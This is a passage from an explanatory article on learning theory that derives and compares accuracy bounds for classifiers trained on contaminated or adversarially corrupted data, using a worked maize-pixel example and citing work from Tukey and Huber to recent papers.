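# Consistency guarantees for classifiers trained on contaminated data: what a contamination bound can and cannot promise

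## What is contaminated training data, and what does a contamination bound say?

A classifier is a function that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as "maize" or "other crop" to a pixel in a satellite image, or "spam" or "not spam" to an email. A learning algorithm, or learner, produces the classifier from training data, which are example inputs with labels attached. Some of these examples are usually wrong. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists causes including human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines, sensor failures and, in settings such as finance and security, deliberate manipulation. Data with such errors are contaminated, and a contamination bound is an upper limit on the accuracy a classifier loses because of the errors.

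*Classification under Data Contamination with Application to Remote Sensing Image Mis-registration* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2011) proves that if a fraction ε of the training data is corrupt, a suitable learner with enough data loses at most ε/(1−ε) in accuracy on clean data, whatever form the corruption takes. With 5% of the data corrupt, the loss is at most 5.3 percentage points.

### Risk and the Bayes rule

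Learning theory models the source of the examples as a probability distribution over pairs of an input x and its label, which here is 0 or 1. The clean distribution, G, is the one on which the classifier will have to perform. The risk of a classifier f, R(f), is the probability that f gives the wrong label to a fresh example from G. The probability under G that the input x has label 1 is p(x). It often lies strictly between 0 and 1 because the input does not determine the label. For example, two pixels of the same colour may show different crops.

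No classifier has lower risk than the one that assigns label 1 where p(x) exceeds one half and label 0 elsewhere. This classifier is the Bayes rule, f*, and its risk is the Bayes risk, R*. As a made-up example, suppose a program has to classify each pixel as maize (label 1) or another crop (label 0) from a single measurement of its greenness.

| Greenness reading | Share of pixels | p(x), the chance of maize | Label under the Bayes rule | Contribution to the Bayes risk |
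|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Medium | 20% | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
| High | 30% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |

The last column adds up to a Bayes risk of 0.16, so every classifier that uses only this reading gets at least 16% of pixels wrong, however much data it was trained on. A classifier that agrees with the Bayes rule on low and high readings but assigns label 0 to medium ones has a risk of 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.03 = 0.20. A classifier's excess risk is its risk minus the Bayes risk of the same distribution, so this classifier has an excess risk of 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The excess is small because p(x) is close to one half at medium readings. The same mistake at high readings would add 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.24 to the risk.

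A learner does not know p(x) and has only examples. One standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the classifier with the fewest errors on the training sample from a class fixed in advance. With enough data, the error rate on the sample is close to the true risk, so the chosen classifier performs nearly as well as the best in the class. However, a narrow class may not contain any classifier close to the Bayes rule.

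The amount of data needed depends on how rich the class of classifiers is. Richness is usually measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight-line boundaries in the plane it is 3, since a line can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but can never split four in all sixteen. Some classes, such as decision trees of unlimited size, have an infinite VC dimension, and the bound of Yan and colleagues does not require the VC dimension to be finite.

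### Mixture contamination

The bound needs a precise account of what "a fraction ε of the data is corrupt" means. Yan and colleagues write the distribution of the training data as

G̃ = (1−ε)G + εH.

In mixture contamination, each training example comes from the clean distribution G with probability 1−ε and from an arbitrary contaminating distribution H with probability ε, called the contamination fraction. Nothing in the data marks which examples came from H. A classifier's risk on the mixture, R̃, is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh example from G̃ = (1−ε)G + εH. This can differ from its clean risk R, its probability of misclassifying a fresh example from G.

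The number of corrupt examples in a sample is random. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) describes a procedure that tosses a weighted coin for each example in a clean dataset and replaces the example with a draw from the other distribution if the coin comes up "corrupt". With 1,000 examples and ε = 5%, this corrupts 50 examples on average, and usually between about 36 and 64.

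The formula covers very different errors, each with its own H. When a careless annotator reverses 5% of the labels at random, H is the clean distribution with every label reversed. In one simulation of wrong feature values, Yan and colleagues gave randomly selected examples the feature values of other examples but kept the labels, so under H the input carries no information about the label. In another, they replaced the feature values with draws from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values, to imitate accidents such as a misplaced decimal point. When an attacker plants examples, the attacker chooses H, which may put all its weight on one input with one false label.

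As Yan and colleagues acknowledge, the model does not cover additive noise, a common kind of error. If an instrument adds a small disturbance to every reading, none of the data remains clean, so no small ε fits the formula.

In the maize example, suppose that ε = 5% and an attacker plants examples with medium readings and the label "other crop". Out of 1,000 training examples, about 950 come from G. Of these, 190 have medium readings, 114 of them maize and 76 other crops. The 50 planted examples raise the count for other crops to 126, a majority. A learner that fits the data will therefore assign label 0 to medium readings, and its clean risk will be 20% instead of 16%. Its owner would have trouble noticing, because on data from the contaminated mixture the wrong classifier has a lower risk R̃ (19.0%) than the Bayes rule for G (20.2%).

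In the mixture model, the attacker chooses H freely but cannot choose which clean examples survive. This suits an attacker who can add data to a collection but cannot edit what is already there. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) uses a harsher model, replacement contamination, in which the attacker sees the clean sample and then chooses which examples to overwrite, up to a fixed fraction. Diochnos similarly distinguishes noise from poisoning attacks by whether chance or the attacker decides which examples can be corrupted.

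### The bound and its values

Let f̃ₙ be the classifier that a learner produces from n examples of the contaminated mixture. The contamination bound is

R(f̃ₙ) − R* ≤ ε/(1−ε) + c(n), where c(n) → 0 as n grows.

As the sample grows, the bound on the classifier's excess risk on clean data approaches ε/(1−ε). The bound holds for every contaminating distribution H and does not depend on G beyond a technical condition. It requires the learner to be universally consistent, which means that for every fixed distribution, the learner's risk tends to the Bayes risk as the sample grows. Given data from G̃, such a learner approaches the Bayes rule of G̃. The first term, ε/(1−ε), limits how much worse that rule can be than f* on clean data, and c(n) accounts for the remaining gap between the learner and that rule.

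The bound, ε/(1−ε), is the ratio of corrupt to clean data, so in percentage points it equals the number of corrupt examples for every hundred clean ones. The proof also compares corrupt with clean data, because corrupt examples can overturn the majority label at an input only if they outweigh the clean majority there. In the maize example, the attack raised the error by 4 points, against a limit of 5.3.

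| Contamination fraction ε | Limit on excess risk, ε/(1−ε) | Resulting limit on clean risk when the Bayes risk is 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 points | 17.0% |
| 5% | 5.3 points | 21.3% |
| 10% | 11.1 points | 27.1% |
| 20% | 25 points | 41% |
| 33% (one third) | 50 points | 66% |

For small ε, the limit is barely more than ε itself, but the gap widens as ε grows. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that gross errors, which are arbitrary mistakes that can occur anywhere in a dataset, affect about 0.1% to 10% of data. Over that range, the bound rises from 0.1 to 11.1 percentage points. Whether a loss of 11 points is tolerable depends on the application, but the limit is still meaningful.

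The guarantee stops being useful at a contamination fraction of one third. Even if a perfect classifier exists, the bound then guarantees only a risk of at most 50%, which a coin toss achieves without any training data. If the labels are partly random, the guarantee stops being useful at a smaller fraction. In the maize example this fraction is about a quarter, because the Bayes risk is 16% and contamination has to add only 34 points for the bound to reach 50%. A classifier trained on heavily contaminated data may still perform well in practice, because the bound allows for the most damaging H, and ordinary sources of error are rarely that damaging.

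### Where the question came from

Statisticians studied contaminated data long before anyone trained a classifier on them. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits the decisive step to a 1960 paper by the American statistician John Tukey on sampling from contaminated distributions. Others had noticed parts of the problem earlier, including Simon Newcomb, who modelled measurement errors with mixtures of normal distributions in 1886. But in Huber's account, Tukey was apparently the first to recognise how badly some standard procedures fail when the data depart only slightly from the assumed distribution. Tukey worried about departures too small to detect, and wrote that "the problem is a large sample problem." A larger sample reduces an estimate's random error but not the error due to contamination, which eventually dominates.

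Peter Huber began studying contaminated data in the 1960s, and the mixture with an arbitrary H is now called Huber contamination, as in the title of *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*. The early work was about estimation, such as finding the centre of a set of measurements when a few of them are badly off.

Computer scientists came to the problem separately. In *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, Valiant (1985) studied how a machine might learn a certain kind of logical formula from examples, some of which could be false. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, credit Valiant with starting the study of such errors. In the model they describe, each request for an example has a fixed probability of producing an error, independent of the other requests. The error may be anything, and an adversary with unlimited computing power may choose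 it, knowing the correct answer and the current state of the learning algorithm. Kearns and Li mention an occasionally faulty teacher and unreliable communication equipment as possible sources of error. They assumed the worst case because they saw no good reason to expect real errors to be well behaved. Valiant suspected that learning under these conditions "is only feasible with very low error rates".

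Malicious errors resemble mixture contamination, except that the adversary can adapt each false example to what came before. Diochnos describes a related framework, equivalent to mixture contamination, in which the adversary must choose a corrupting distribution before the sample is drawn.

Yan and colleagues came to the question through satellite images. Programs that map land use often combine many images of the same ground from different dates, and the images never line up exactly. An image may be slightly tilted or shifted relative to the true map, an error called mis-registration, so a pixel near the edge of a field may carry the label of the field next door. Earlier remote sensing work had suggested that errors below half a pixel are acceptable. According to Yan and colleagues, that precision is rarely achievable, so it mattered how much misalignment reduces accuracy.

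Remote-sensing researchers usually measured mis-registration as a shift in pixels. Yan and colleagues realized that this measure could not yield a general law, because the same shift does little harm in a large forest and a great deal in a patchwork of small maize and rice fields. They instead used the proportion of affected pixels, ε, which made the problem one of mixture contamination. That model treats corrupt examples as independent of one another, but the wrong pixels in a shifted image may be correlated, a limitation that Yan and colleagues acknowledge.

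The bound concerns the average error on clean data in the limit of a large sample. This average can hide large errors on particular inputs. In the maize example, the 4 points of extra risk fall entirely on pixels with medium readings, where the error rate rises from 40% to 60%, and the error rate is unchanged on all other pixels. The restriction to clean data matters because a test set from the contaminated mixture would have ranked the two classifiers in the wrong order. The cap of ε/(1−ε) applies only to the part of the loss that persists however many contaminated examples the learner receives. Any actual dataset also adds c(n), which the bound does not quantify.

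## How is the bound derived, and is it tight?

The bound follows from a fact about averages. A classifier's risk on the mixture is the weighted average of its risks on G and H, with weights 1−ε and ε. If R_H(f) is the probability that f misclassifies a fresh example from H, then

R̃(f) = (1−ε)R(f) + εR_H(f).

The two mixture risks in the maize example come from this calculation. The clean Bayes rule f* gets every planted example wrong, so its mixture risk is 0.95 × 0.16 + 0.05 × 1 = 20.2%. The rule learned from the contaminated data gets every planted example right, so its mixture risk is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0 = 19.0%.

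The identity holds only if the remaining clean examples are a fair sample of G. It fails under replacement contamination, where the adversary chooses which clean examples to overwrite. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* explains that the limit for ERM in that case is about 2ε.

### The direct derivation

Solving the identity for the clean risk gives R(f) = [R̃(f) − εR_H(f)]/(1−ε). The same formula holds for f*, whose clean risk is R*. Subtracting one from the other gives

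R(f) − R* = {[R̃(f) − R̃(f*)] + ε[R_H(f*) − R_H(f)]} / (1−ε).

This is still an exact equality, but nobody who sees only contaminated data can compute the right-hand side. Two worst-case substitutions fix that. No classifier has a lower risk on the mixture than R̃*, the Bayes risk of G̃, so R̃(f*) is at least R̃*. And R_H(f*) − R_H(f) is a difference between two probabilities, so it is at most 1. Therefore

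R(f) − R* ≤ [R̃(f) − R̃* + ε] / (1−ε).

The difference R̃(f) − R̃* is the classifier's excess risk on the mixture G̃, which more data can reduce. The ε added to it accounts for contamination, which can cause excess risk on clean data even for a perfect learner of G̃. The bound divides by 1−ε because clean data make up only that share of the mixture. If all of a classifier's excess errors on the mixture fall on clean examples, their rate rises when the corrupt examples are removed. With ε = 5%, a classifier whose risk on the mixture is one percentage point above the minimum has an excess risk of at most (1 + 5)/0.95 = 6.3 points on clean data.

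The inequality holds for every classifier, regardless of how it was trained or on how many examples. Universal consistency matters only because it makes R̃(f̃ₙ) − R̃* go to zero as n grows, which leaves ε/(1−ε) as the bound.

The exact equality also shows where the slack comes from. In the maize example, the limit is 5.26 points and the actual loss is 4. The second substitution adds no slack, because f* gets every planted example wrong and the new rule gets every one right. The slack comes entirely from the first substitution, because the risk of f* on the mixture is 1.2 points above the minimum. Dividing 1.2 by 0.95 gives 1.26 points, the gap between 5.26 and 4. The attacker needed just over 38 of the 50 planted examples to overturn the majority for maize, so about a dozen were unnecessary.

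### The route through the Bayes rule

Yan and colleagues proved the bound differently, by following what contamination does at each input. Let f̃* be the Bayes rule of the mixture. They split the loss into

R(f̃ₙ) − R* = [R(f̃ₙ) − R(f̃*)] + [R(f̃*) − R*].

The first bracket is their c(n). By their convergence theorem, it goes to zero for a universally consistent learner. It can be negative, since a learner that has not yet fit the contamination may do better on clean data than f̃*. Their main theorem concerns the second bracket, the loss of a learner that has fit the mixture perfectly. Its proof has four steps.

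1. **The cost of a wrong label.** At an input x, the better label is wrong with probability min(p(x), 1−p(x)) and the other label with probability max(p(x), 1−p(x)). The difference is |2p(x) − 1|. So R(f̃*) − R* is the average of |2p(x) − 1| over clean inputs, counting only those where f̃* and f* disagree.

2. **The shift in p(x).** Let g and h be the densities of the inputs under G and H. The share of training examples at x that are corrupt is α(x) = εh(x)/[(1−ε)g(x) + εh(x)]. If p_H(x) is the probability of label 1 at x under H, the mixture's probability of label 1 is p̃(x) = [1−α(x)]p(x) + α(x)p_H(x). For medium readings in the maize example, 50 of 240 examples are corrupt and none of those has label 1, so p̃ = (190/240) × 0.6 = 0.475.

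3. **The flip.** The Bayes rule changes its label at x only if p̃(x) falls on the other side of one half from p(x). The clean majority at x has a lead of (1−ε)g(x)|2p(x) − 1|, and the corrupt examples can overcome at most their own weight, εh(x). A flip therefore requires |2p(x) − 1| ≤ [ε/(1−ε)] × h(x)/g(x).

4. **The average.** Wherever a flip occurs, the right-hand side of that condition is at least as large as the cost, |2p(x) − 1|. Averaging it over all clean inputs gives an upper limit on the total cost. The average of h(x)/g(x) under G is at most 1, because multiplying by g(x) cancels the denominator and leaves the total probability of H. The limit is ε/(1−ε).

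The adversary has ε/(1−ε) units of corrupt data for every unit of clean data. Flipping the classifier's label at an input takes at least as much corrupt data as the clean accuracy lost, so the total loss is at most ε/(1−ε). For example, medium readings make up 20% of clean pixels, and the clean majority label leads by 0.2 there, so flipping them takes 0.04 units of corrupt data and lowers clean accuracy by 4 percentage points.

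### What each derivation assumes

The theorem of Yan and colleagues requires G to have a density. If an attacker plants every false example at one exact value of a continuous measurement, the ratio h(x)/g(x) has no ordinary meaning. The conclusion still holds because a single value has probability zero under G, but this case needs separate treatment in the proof. The direct derivation does not involve individual inputs and needs no density.

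Ties are a more serious problem for the convergence argument of Yan and colleagues, which assumes that p̃(x) is almost never exactly one half. An adversary can make p̃(x) equal one half across a whole region. A learner may then switch between the two labels there forever, which does not affect its risk on the mixture but can greatly change its clean risk, so c(n) need not converge. The direct derivation avoids this problem because it uses only the risk on the mixture, which is the same whichever label the learner picks in a tied region.

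The direct derivation also covers any number of labels, because the identity does. Yan and colleagues instead extend their result by applying the two-label bound repeatedly, which gives a larger upper limit on the loss. For four equally common classes and ε = 5%, their formula gives a limit of 11.4 points, while the direct derivation still gives 5.3.

The identity gives only the total, but the longer derivation also identifies the inputs where the learned label can change. These are the inputs where corrupt examples are dense relative to clean ones or where the clean majority is small.

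Yan and colleagues also compare their bound with one that Ben-David and colleagues proved for domain adaptation, where a classifier is trained on one distribution and used on another. With unlimited data, the domain adaptation bound allows the risk on clean data to exceed the risk on the training distribution by ε + λ, where λ is the lowest sum of the two risks that any single classifier in the class achieves. In the maize example λ is 16% + 20.2% = 36.2%, which makes the bound nearly useless. The bound needs λ because it compares the two distributions using unlabelled inputs, so it must allow separately for disagreement about labels. The mixture formula limits the effect of differences in both inputs and labels at once, because it implies that R(f) − R̃(f) equals ε[R(f) − R_H(f)], which cannot exceed ε.

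### A case that reaches the bound

Suppose the input is a continuous measurement and p(x) = 0.9 everywhere. The Bayes rule assigns label 1 to every input and has a risk of 10%. With ε = 10%, the limit on the loss is 11.1 percentage points.

An adversary can label all the corrupt examples 0 and spread them evenly over a region that contains a share m of the clean inputs. Out of 10,000 training examples, 9,000 are clean and 9,000m of those fall in the region. Among these, label 1 outnumbers label 0 by 7,200m examples, or 80% of the total. The 1,000 corrupt examples overturn that lead if m is below 1,000/7,200, which is just under 0.139. Accuracy on clean inputs in the region then falls by 80 percentage points.

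| Share of clean inputs in the region | Label 1 among the training examples there | Label under the Bayes rule of the mixture | Loss on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.9% | 0 | 4.0 points |
| 10% | 42.6% | 0 | 8.0 points |
| 13% | 48.5% | 0 | 10.4 points |
| 13.8% | 49.9% | 0 | 11.04 points |
| 15% | 51.7% | 1 | none |

When the region is small, flipping its majority label takes only some of the corrupt examples, and the rest have no further effect. But if the region is slightly too large, the corrupt examples can't flip the majority, and there is no loss. As m approaches 0.1389 from below, the loss approaches 0.8 × 0.1389 = 0.111, which is ε/(1−ε). At m = 0.1389 the two labels tie. Because the Bayes rule as defined here assigns label 0 to ties, the loss then equals the bound.

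This contradicts part of Yan and colleagues' theorem, which gives equality "if and only if" ε = (0.5 − R*)/(1 − R*) and H meets two further conditions, one on where its inputs fall and one requiring its labels always to oppose the clean majority. With R* = 10%, the formula gives ε = 44.4%, but the example gets arbitrarily close to the bound at ε = 10%, and the same construction works at any smaller ε.

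The slip is in the last step of their proof. Equality there does require |2p(x) − 1| to equal [ε/(1−ε)] × h(x)/g(x) at every input that H touches. They impose this at every input, and so overlook the possibility that H leaves most of the space alone. Untouched inputs contribute nothing to either side. (Their formula for h also lacks a factor of two: as printed, it integrates to one half.)

Their value of ε is the smallest at which the adversary can flip the Bayes rule's prediction on the whole input space. In the example this happens at 44.4%, where the contaminated Bayes rule can be wrong wherever the clean one was right, giving it a clean risk of 90%. This is also the largest ε at which the bound can hold with equality. Beyond it the bound keeps rising, but the excess risk cannot exceed 1 − 2R* because no classifier has a clean risk above 1 − R*.

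The maize example shows the same thing, but with only three possible readings. The formula of Yan and colleagues gives equality between the bound and the loss at ε = 40.5%. But flipping the medium readings takes a budget of only 0.04, which the adversary has once ε reaches 1/26, or 3.85%, and at that point both the bound and the loss are 4 points. Below 3.85%, no contamination changes the Bayes rule. Above it, the worst possible loss stays at 4 points until ε reaches 19.4%, when the adversary can flip the high readings instead. Because the adversary has to flip a whole group or nothing, the bound is exact at some values of ε and loose between them.

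### Why no learner can guarantee less

The tight case concerns a learner that fits the mixture faithfully. Kearns and Li proved that even a more sophisticated learner, designed with the knowledge that 10% of its data are false, cannot overcome the attack. Diochnos gives a shorter version of their argument that needs only two possible inputs.

There are two inputs, u and v, and v makes up one ninth of the clean data. The label of u is always 1. The label of v is either always 1 or always 0, and the learner has to find out which. In each case, an adversary with ε = 10% adds copies of v with the wrong label.

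| Training example | Frequency if the true label of v is 1 | Frequency if the true label of v is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| u with label 1 | 0.8 (clean) | 0.8 (clean) |
| v with label 1 | 0.1 (clean) | 0.1 (planted) |
| v with label 0 | 0.1 (planted) | 0.1 (clean) |

The learner receives the same distribution in both cases, so more data, more computing power, or exact knowledge of ε would not help. Whichever label a classifier assigns to v, it is wrong in one of the two cases, where it misclassifies one ninth of clean data, or 11.1%. The Bayes risk is zero, so all of this error is excess risk. In general, if v makes up a share e of the clean data, the two contaminated distributions become identical at ε = e/(1+e), or equivalently e = ε/(1−ε).

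Kearns and Li let the learner request positive and negative examples separately, so their own construction uses four inputs. In their summary, a learner aiming for 90% accuracy can tolerate less than about 10% error in its data; the exact figure is 9.1%. The adversary in their proof repeats one false example and uses none of the special powers their model allows. Repeating one example is an ordinary choice of H, so the result also applies to mixture contamination.

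Knowing that the true rule is simple does not help much either, because the argument requires only two candidate rules that agree on one input and disagree on another. Diochnos gives an example with two logical rules. The first assigns label 1 when the first n−1 conditions hold, and the second also requires the last condition. The rules disagree on an input that meets every condition except the last, so that input serves as v.

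The same threshold appears throughout robust statistics. Chen, Gao and Ren proved a general lower bound in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) and restated it in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015). The bound uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If two clean distributions are within ε/(1−ε) of each other, an adversary can make them indistinguishable, whatever the statistician is trying to estimate. The adversary does this by contaminating each distribution with what the other has in excess. In the example with u and v, the two clean distributions are one ninth apart, and the excess of each is the input v with the label that distribution gives it.

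Improving the bound therefore requires knowing something about H. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, study data with wrong labels but sound inputs, and their bound has the same two parts as the direct derivation. They define a relative signal strength, which for two labels is (p̃(x) − ½)/(p(x) − ½), or zero if the noise moves the probability across one half. For any κ above zero, the clean excess risk is at most the share of inputs whose signal strength is κ or less, plus 1/κ times the excess risk on the noisy data. If noise flips 30% of labels at random, regardless of the input, the signal strength is 0.4 everywhere. The first term is then zero for any κ below 0.4, and the clean excess risk disappears with enough data, whereas the bound for an arbitrary H would allow an excess risk of 43 percentage points.

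Randomising the classifier also lowers the worst-case clean risk, and it requires no knowledge of H. If the classifier tosses a fair coin at v, it errs there half the time whichever label is true, so its clean risk is 5.6% in both cases instead of 0% in one and 11.1% in the other. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1999 that no learner can guarantee less than half of ε/(1−ε), and came close to that figure only with more examples than there are possible inputs. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, they reached six sevenths of ε/(1−ε). *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives a learner that approaches half of ε/(1−ε) with a sample proportional to the VC dimension. It chooses at random among classifiers that each take a majority vote of up to seven rules from the class. The result assumes that the clean label is a fixed function of the input, as in the example with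 u and v.

Blanc also points out that the lower limit for deterministic classifiers depends on heavy inputs, meaning single inputs, such as v, that occur often in the data. Without heavy inputs, a deterministic classifier can assign label 1 to about half of the disputed inputs and label 0 to the rest, and do about as well as the randomised one. In the case with p(x) = 0.9 everywhere, splitting the attacked region finely in this way would reduce the loss from 11.1 points to 5.6. A universally consistent learner does not do this. If label 0 has even a slight majority in the region, assigning 0 throughout gives a lower risk on the mixture, and a consistent learner's risk must approach the minimum.

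## How does the guarantee depend on the kind of corruption?

The limit of ε/(1−ε) assumes that the corrupt examples are chosen at random. An adversary who sees the data before choosing which examples to corrupt can do more harm with the same ε, and the limit on the loss rises to 2ε. An adversary who can only delete examples can do slightly less harm than in the random case, and the limit is ε.

### Chance or choice

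Under malicious noise, the model that Kearns and Li studied, the examples to corrupt are chosen at random, whereas under replacement contamination, which learning theorists call nasty noise, the adversary chooses them.

Suppose ε = 5% and 5% of the clean examples are maize pixels with the same rare reading. Under malicious noise, about 95% of those examples reach the learner intact. Under replacement contamination, the adversary can overwrite all of them, so the learner might never see a correct label for that reading.

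Universal consistency assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, so it does not cover examples from an adversary who reacts to the sample. Most guarantees for corruption chosen by an adversary instead concern learners that pick a classifier from a class of finite VC dimension. When the clean sample is large, every classifier in such a class has an error rate on that sample close to its true risk. A bound on a classifier's error rate on the original sample therefore gives nearly the same bound on its risk under the clean distribution, however the adversary then corrupts the sample.

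A standard way to make a learner more reliable is to train several classifiers and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual argument for this method fails under replacement contamination. The adversary has seen the held-out examples along with the rest of the data, so the classifiers are no longer independent of them. They proved that a more careful procedure still works.

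### Deletion, addition and replacement

Counting examples gives the limits for all three. Suppose the clean labels follow some rule exactly, and ERM chooses from a class that contains this rule. Take 1,000 clean examples and ε = 10%.

If the adversary deletes 100 of 1,000 clean examples, the true rule makes no errors on the remaining 900, so the rule that ERM chooses makes none either. That rule can still be wrong on all 100 deleted examples, which are 10% of the clean data.

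In mixture contamination, the true rule is wrong on at most the 100 or so contaminated examples, so the rule ERM picks makes at most about 100 errors on the whole sample. The 900 or so clean examples are a random sample from the clean distribution, so even if all the errors fall on them, the clean risk is at most about 100/900, or 11.1%, which is the usual bound ε/(1−ε).

In replacement contamination, ERM's choice again makes at most 100 errors on the data it receives, and they may again all fall on the remaining clean examples. But those examples are no longer a fair sample, and ERM's choice may also be wrong on all 100 examples the adversary removed, which makes 200 errors on the original 1,000. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* uses this count to explain why ERM's limit is 2ε.

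| Corruption with ε = 10% | Clean examples the learner receives | Most errors on them | Most errors on the clean examples it does not receive | Limit on clean risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 900 | 0 | 100 | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Mixture | 900 | 100 | Same rate as on the others | 100/900 = 11.1% |
| Replacement | 900 | 100 | 100 | 200/1,000 = 20% |

The limits also hold for the excess risk when the clean labels are partly random, as in the maize example. For deletion, let G′ be the distribution of the examples that remain and D the distribution of the deleted ones. Then G = (1−ε)G′ + εD. This is the mixture formula again, but now the clean distribution is the mixture. With R′ and R_D for the risks on G′ and D,

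R(f) − R* = (1−ε)[R′(f) − R′(f*)] + ε[R_D(f) − R_D(f*)].

The first bracket is at most the classifier's excess risk on G′, which more data can reduce. The second bracket is a difference between two probabilities, so it is at most 1 and contributes at most ε to the bound. The bound has no 1/(1−ε) factor here because the deleted examples belong to the clean data on which the classifier is judged.

For replacement, the argument starts from the fact that overwriting a fraction ε of the data changes the frequency of any kind of example by at most ε. A classifier f can therefore look better on the contaminated data than it is, but only by ε, so R̃(f) is at least R(f) − ε. The clean Bayes rule f* can look worse than it is, again by at most ε, so R̃(f*) is at most R* + ε. Subtracting gives

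R(f) − R* ≤ [R̃(f) − R̃(f*)] + 2ε.

The bracket is at most the classifier's excess risk on the contaminated data, which leaves 2ε.

In the maize example, the number of examples the adversary needs depends on the kind of corruption. Of 1,000 clean examples, 200 have medium readings, 120 of them maize and 80 other crops, so maize leads by 40. Deleting a maize example narrows the lead by one, so an adversary who only deletes needs just over 4% of the data. An adversary in the mixture model needs just over 3.85%. Replacement takes just over 2%, because overwriting a maize example with one of another crop narrows the lead by two. The resulting loss of accuracy is 4 percentage points, twice the fraction replaced. Overturning the prediction for high readings lowers accuracy by 24 points, and it takes a contamination fraction of 19.4% in the mixture model but only 12% with replacement.

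### When only the labels change

If an adversary can change labels but not inputs, and chooses which labels to flip, the limit for any deterministic classifier is still 2ε, the same as when the adversary can rewrite whole examples. ERM picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest of the labels it receives. The true rule disagrees with at most a fraction ε of them, so ERM's choice does too. Those labels are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the examples, so ERM's choice disagrees with the true rule on at most 2ε.

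The limit ε/(1−ε) assumes a mixture, where corruption takes from all kinds of clean example in proportion, so each kind keeps at least a share 1−ε of its original frequency. Chosen flips can be concentrated on one kind, so it is a mistake to treat a dataset with 2% of its labels flipped this way as a mixture with ε = 2%. In the maize example, flipping 21 of the 120 medium maize labels is enough to change the Bayes rule. Only 99, or 82.5%, keep their label, so the smallest ε that describes these data as a mixture is 17.5%. The mixture bound at that value allows a loss of 21.2 points, while the limit for chosen flips is 2 × 2.1% = 4.2 points and the actual loss is 4. If the adversary flips every label of some kind of clean example, that kind disappears from the data and no ε below 1 fits the mixture formula.

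If the labels an adversary may flip are selected at random, the loss can vanish, as it does with random flips. Diochnos notes that when each input has one correct label, learning remains possible at any selection rate below one half, and that letting the adversary choose which of the selected labels to flip makes the problem no harder than flipping them all.

Being able to choose which examples to corrupt can matter more than being able to rewrite them. At ε = 10%, an adversary who can rewrite whole examples, but only randomly selected ones, can raise a learner's error by 11.1 percentage points, while one who can change only labels, but chooses which, can raise it by 20.

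The guarantee also depends on which labels the test uses. Blanc points out that ERM's error is only about ε if the test data carry the adversary's labels too. The 2ε applies to error measured against the true labels.

### Two truths behind the same data

These limits describe the worst case for ERM, and no deterministic classifier can guarantee a lower error. For malicious noise, this follows from the example with inputs u and v, where the adversary makes the two labels of v equally common whichever is true. If v makes up a share e of the clean data, this takes a noise rate of e/(1+e), so no deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below e at that rate. A higher rate does not help the learner, as Diochnos remarks, because the adversary can use the extra opportunities to return honest examples.

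Learning is possible at noise rates just below the threshold, but it takes many examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that if the noise rate is Δ below e/(1+e), a learner for a class of VC dimension d needs at least on the order of e/Δ² + d/Δ examples. Ignoring constant factors, the first term for e = 10% is 1,000 when the noise rate is one percentage point below the threshold and 100,000 when it is a tenth of a point below.

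Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, who introduced nasty noise in 2002, used the same idea for replacement contamination. As Blanc retells it, the adversary only needs to aim for an equal mix of the two candidate rules. Suppose v makes up 20% of the clean data and ε = 10%. Whether the true label of v is 0 or 1, the adversary flips half of its labels, so the learner sees v with label 1 in 10% of the data and with label 0 in another 10%. Whichever label a classifier gives to v, it is wrong on 20% of the clean data in one of the two cases.

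The contested input v can have almost twice the probability it can have under malicious noise, because the adversary can now change clean copies of v. The adversary in this proof changes only labels, so the proof also applies to label-only corruption.

### What a coin toss gains

Tossing a fair coin at v halves the worst-case error, as it does under malicious noise. If v makes up 20% of the clean data, the error is 10% whichever rule is true, whereas a fixed prediction at v gives an error of 0% under one rule and 20% under the other.

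Blanc worked out the lowest error that randomised classifiers can guarantee for each kind of corruption. The percentages are for ε = 10% and a large sample.

| Kind of corruption | Deterministic classifier | Randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | ε/(1−ε) = 11.1% | Half of ε/(1−ε) = 5.6% |
| Replacement, input distribution unknown | 2ε = 20% | 1.5ε = 15% |
| Replacement, input distribution known | 2ε = 20% | ε = 10% |
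| Labels only, chosen by the adversary | 2ε = 20% | ε = 10% |

All of these results assume that the clean label is a fixed function of the input and that this function belongs to a class of finite VC dimension. In the maize example the clean labels are partly random, so the randomised figures do not apply to it.

Randomising halves the error in every row except one. With replacement and an unknown input distribution, the adversary has a second trick, which is to hide an input. Suppose the inputs and their clean frequencies are as follows:

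- a contested input makes up 9% of the clean data;
- a hidden input makes up 10%;
- 81 ordinary inputs make up 1% each.

The adversary uses its 10% budget to overwrite every copy of the hidden input. It turns nine tenths of these examples into copies of the contested input with the wrong label, and in the other tenth it keeps the hidden input but makes the label wrong. The contested input now makes up 18% of the learner's data, with its two labels equally common. Each of the 82 other inputs makes up 1% and always has the same label.

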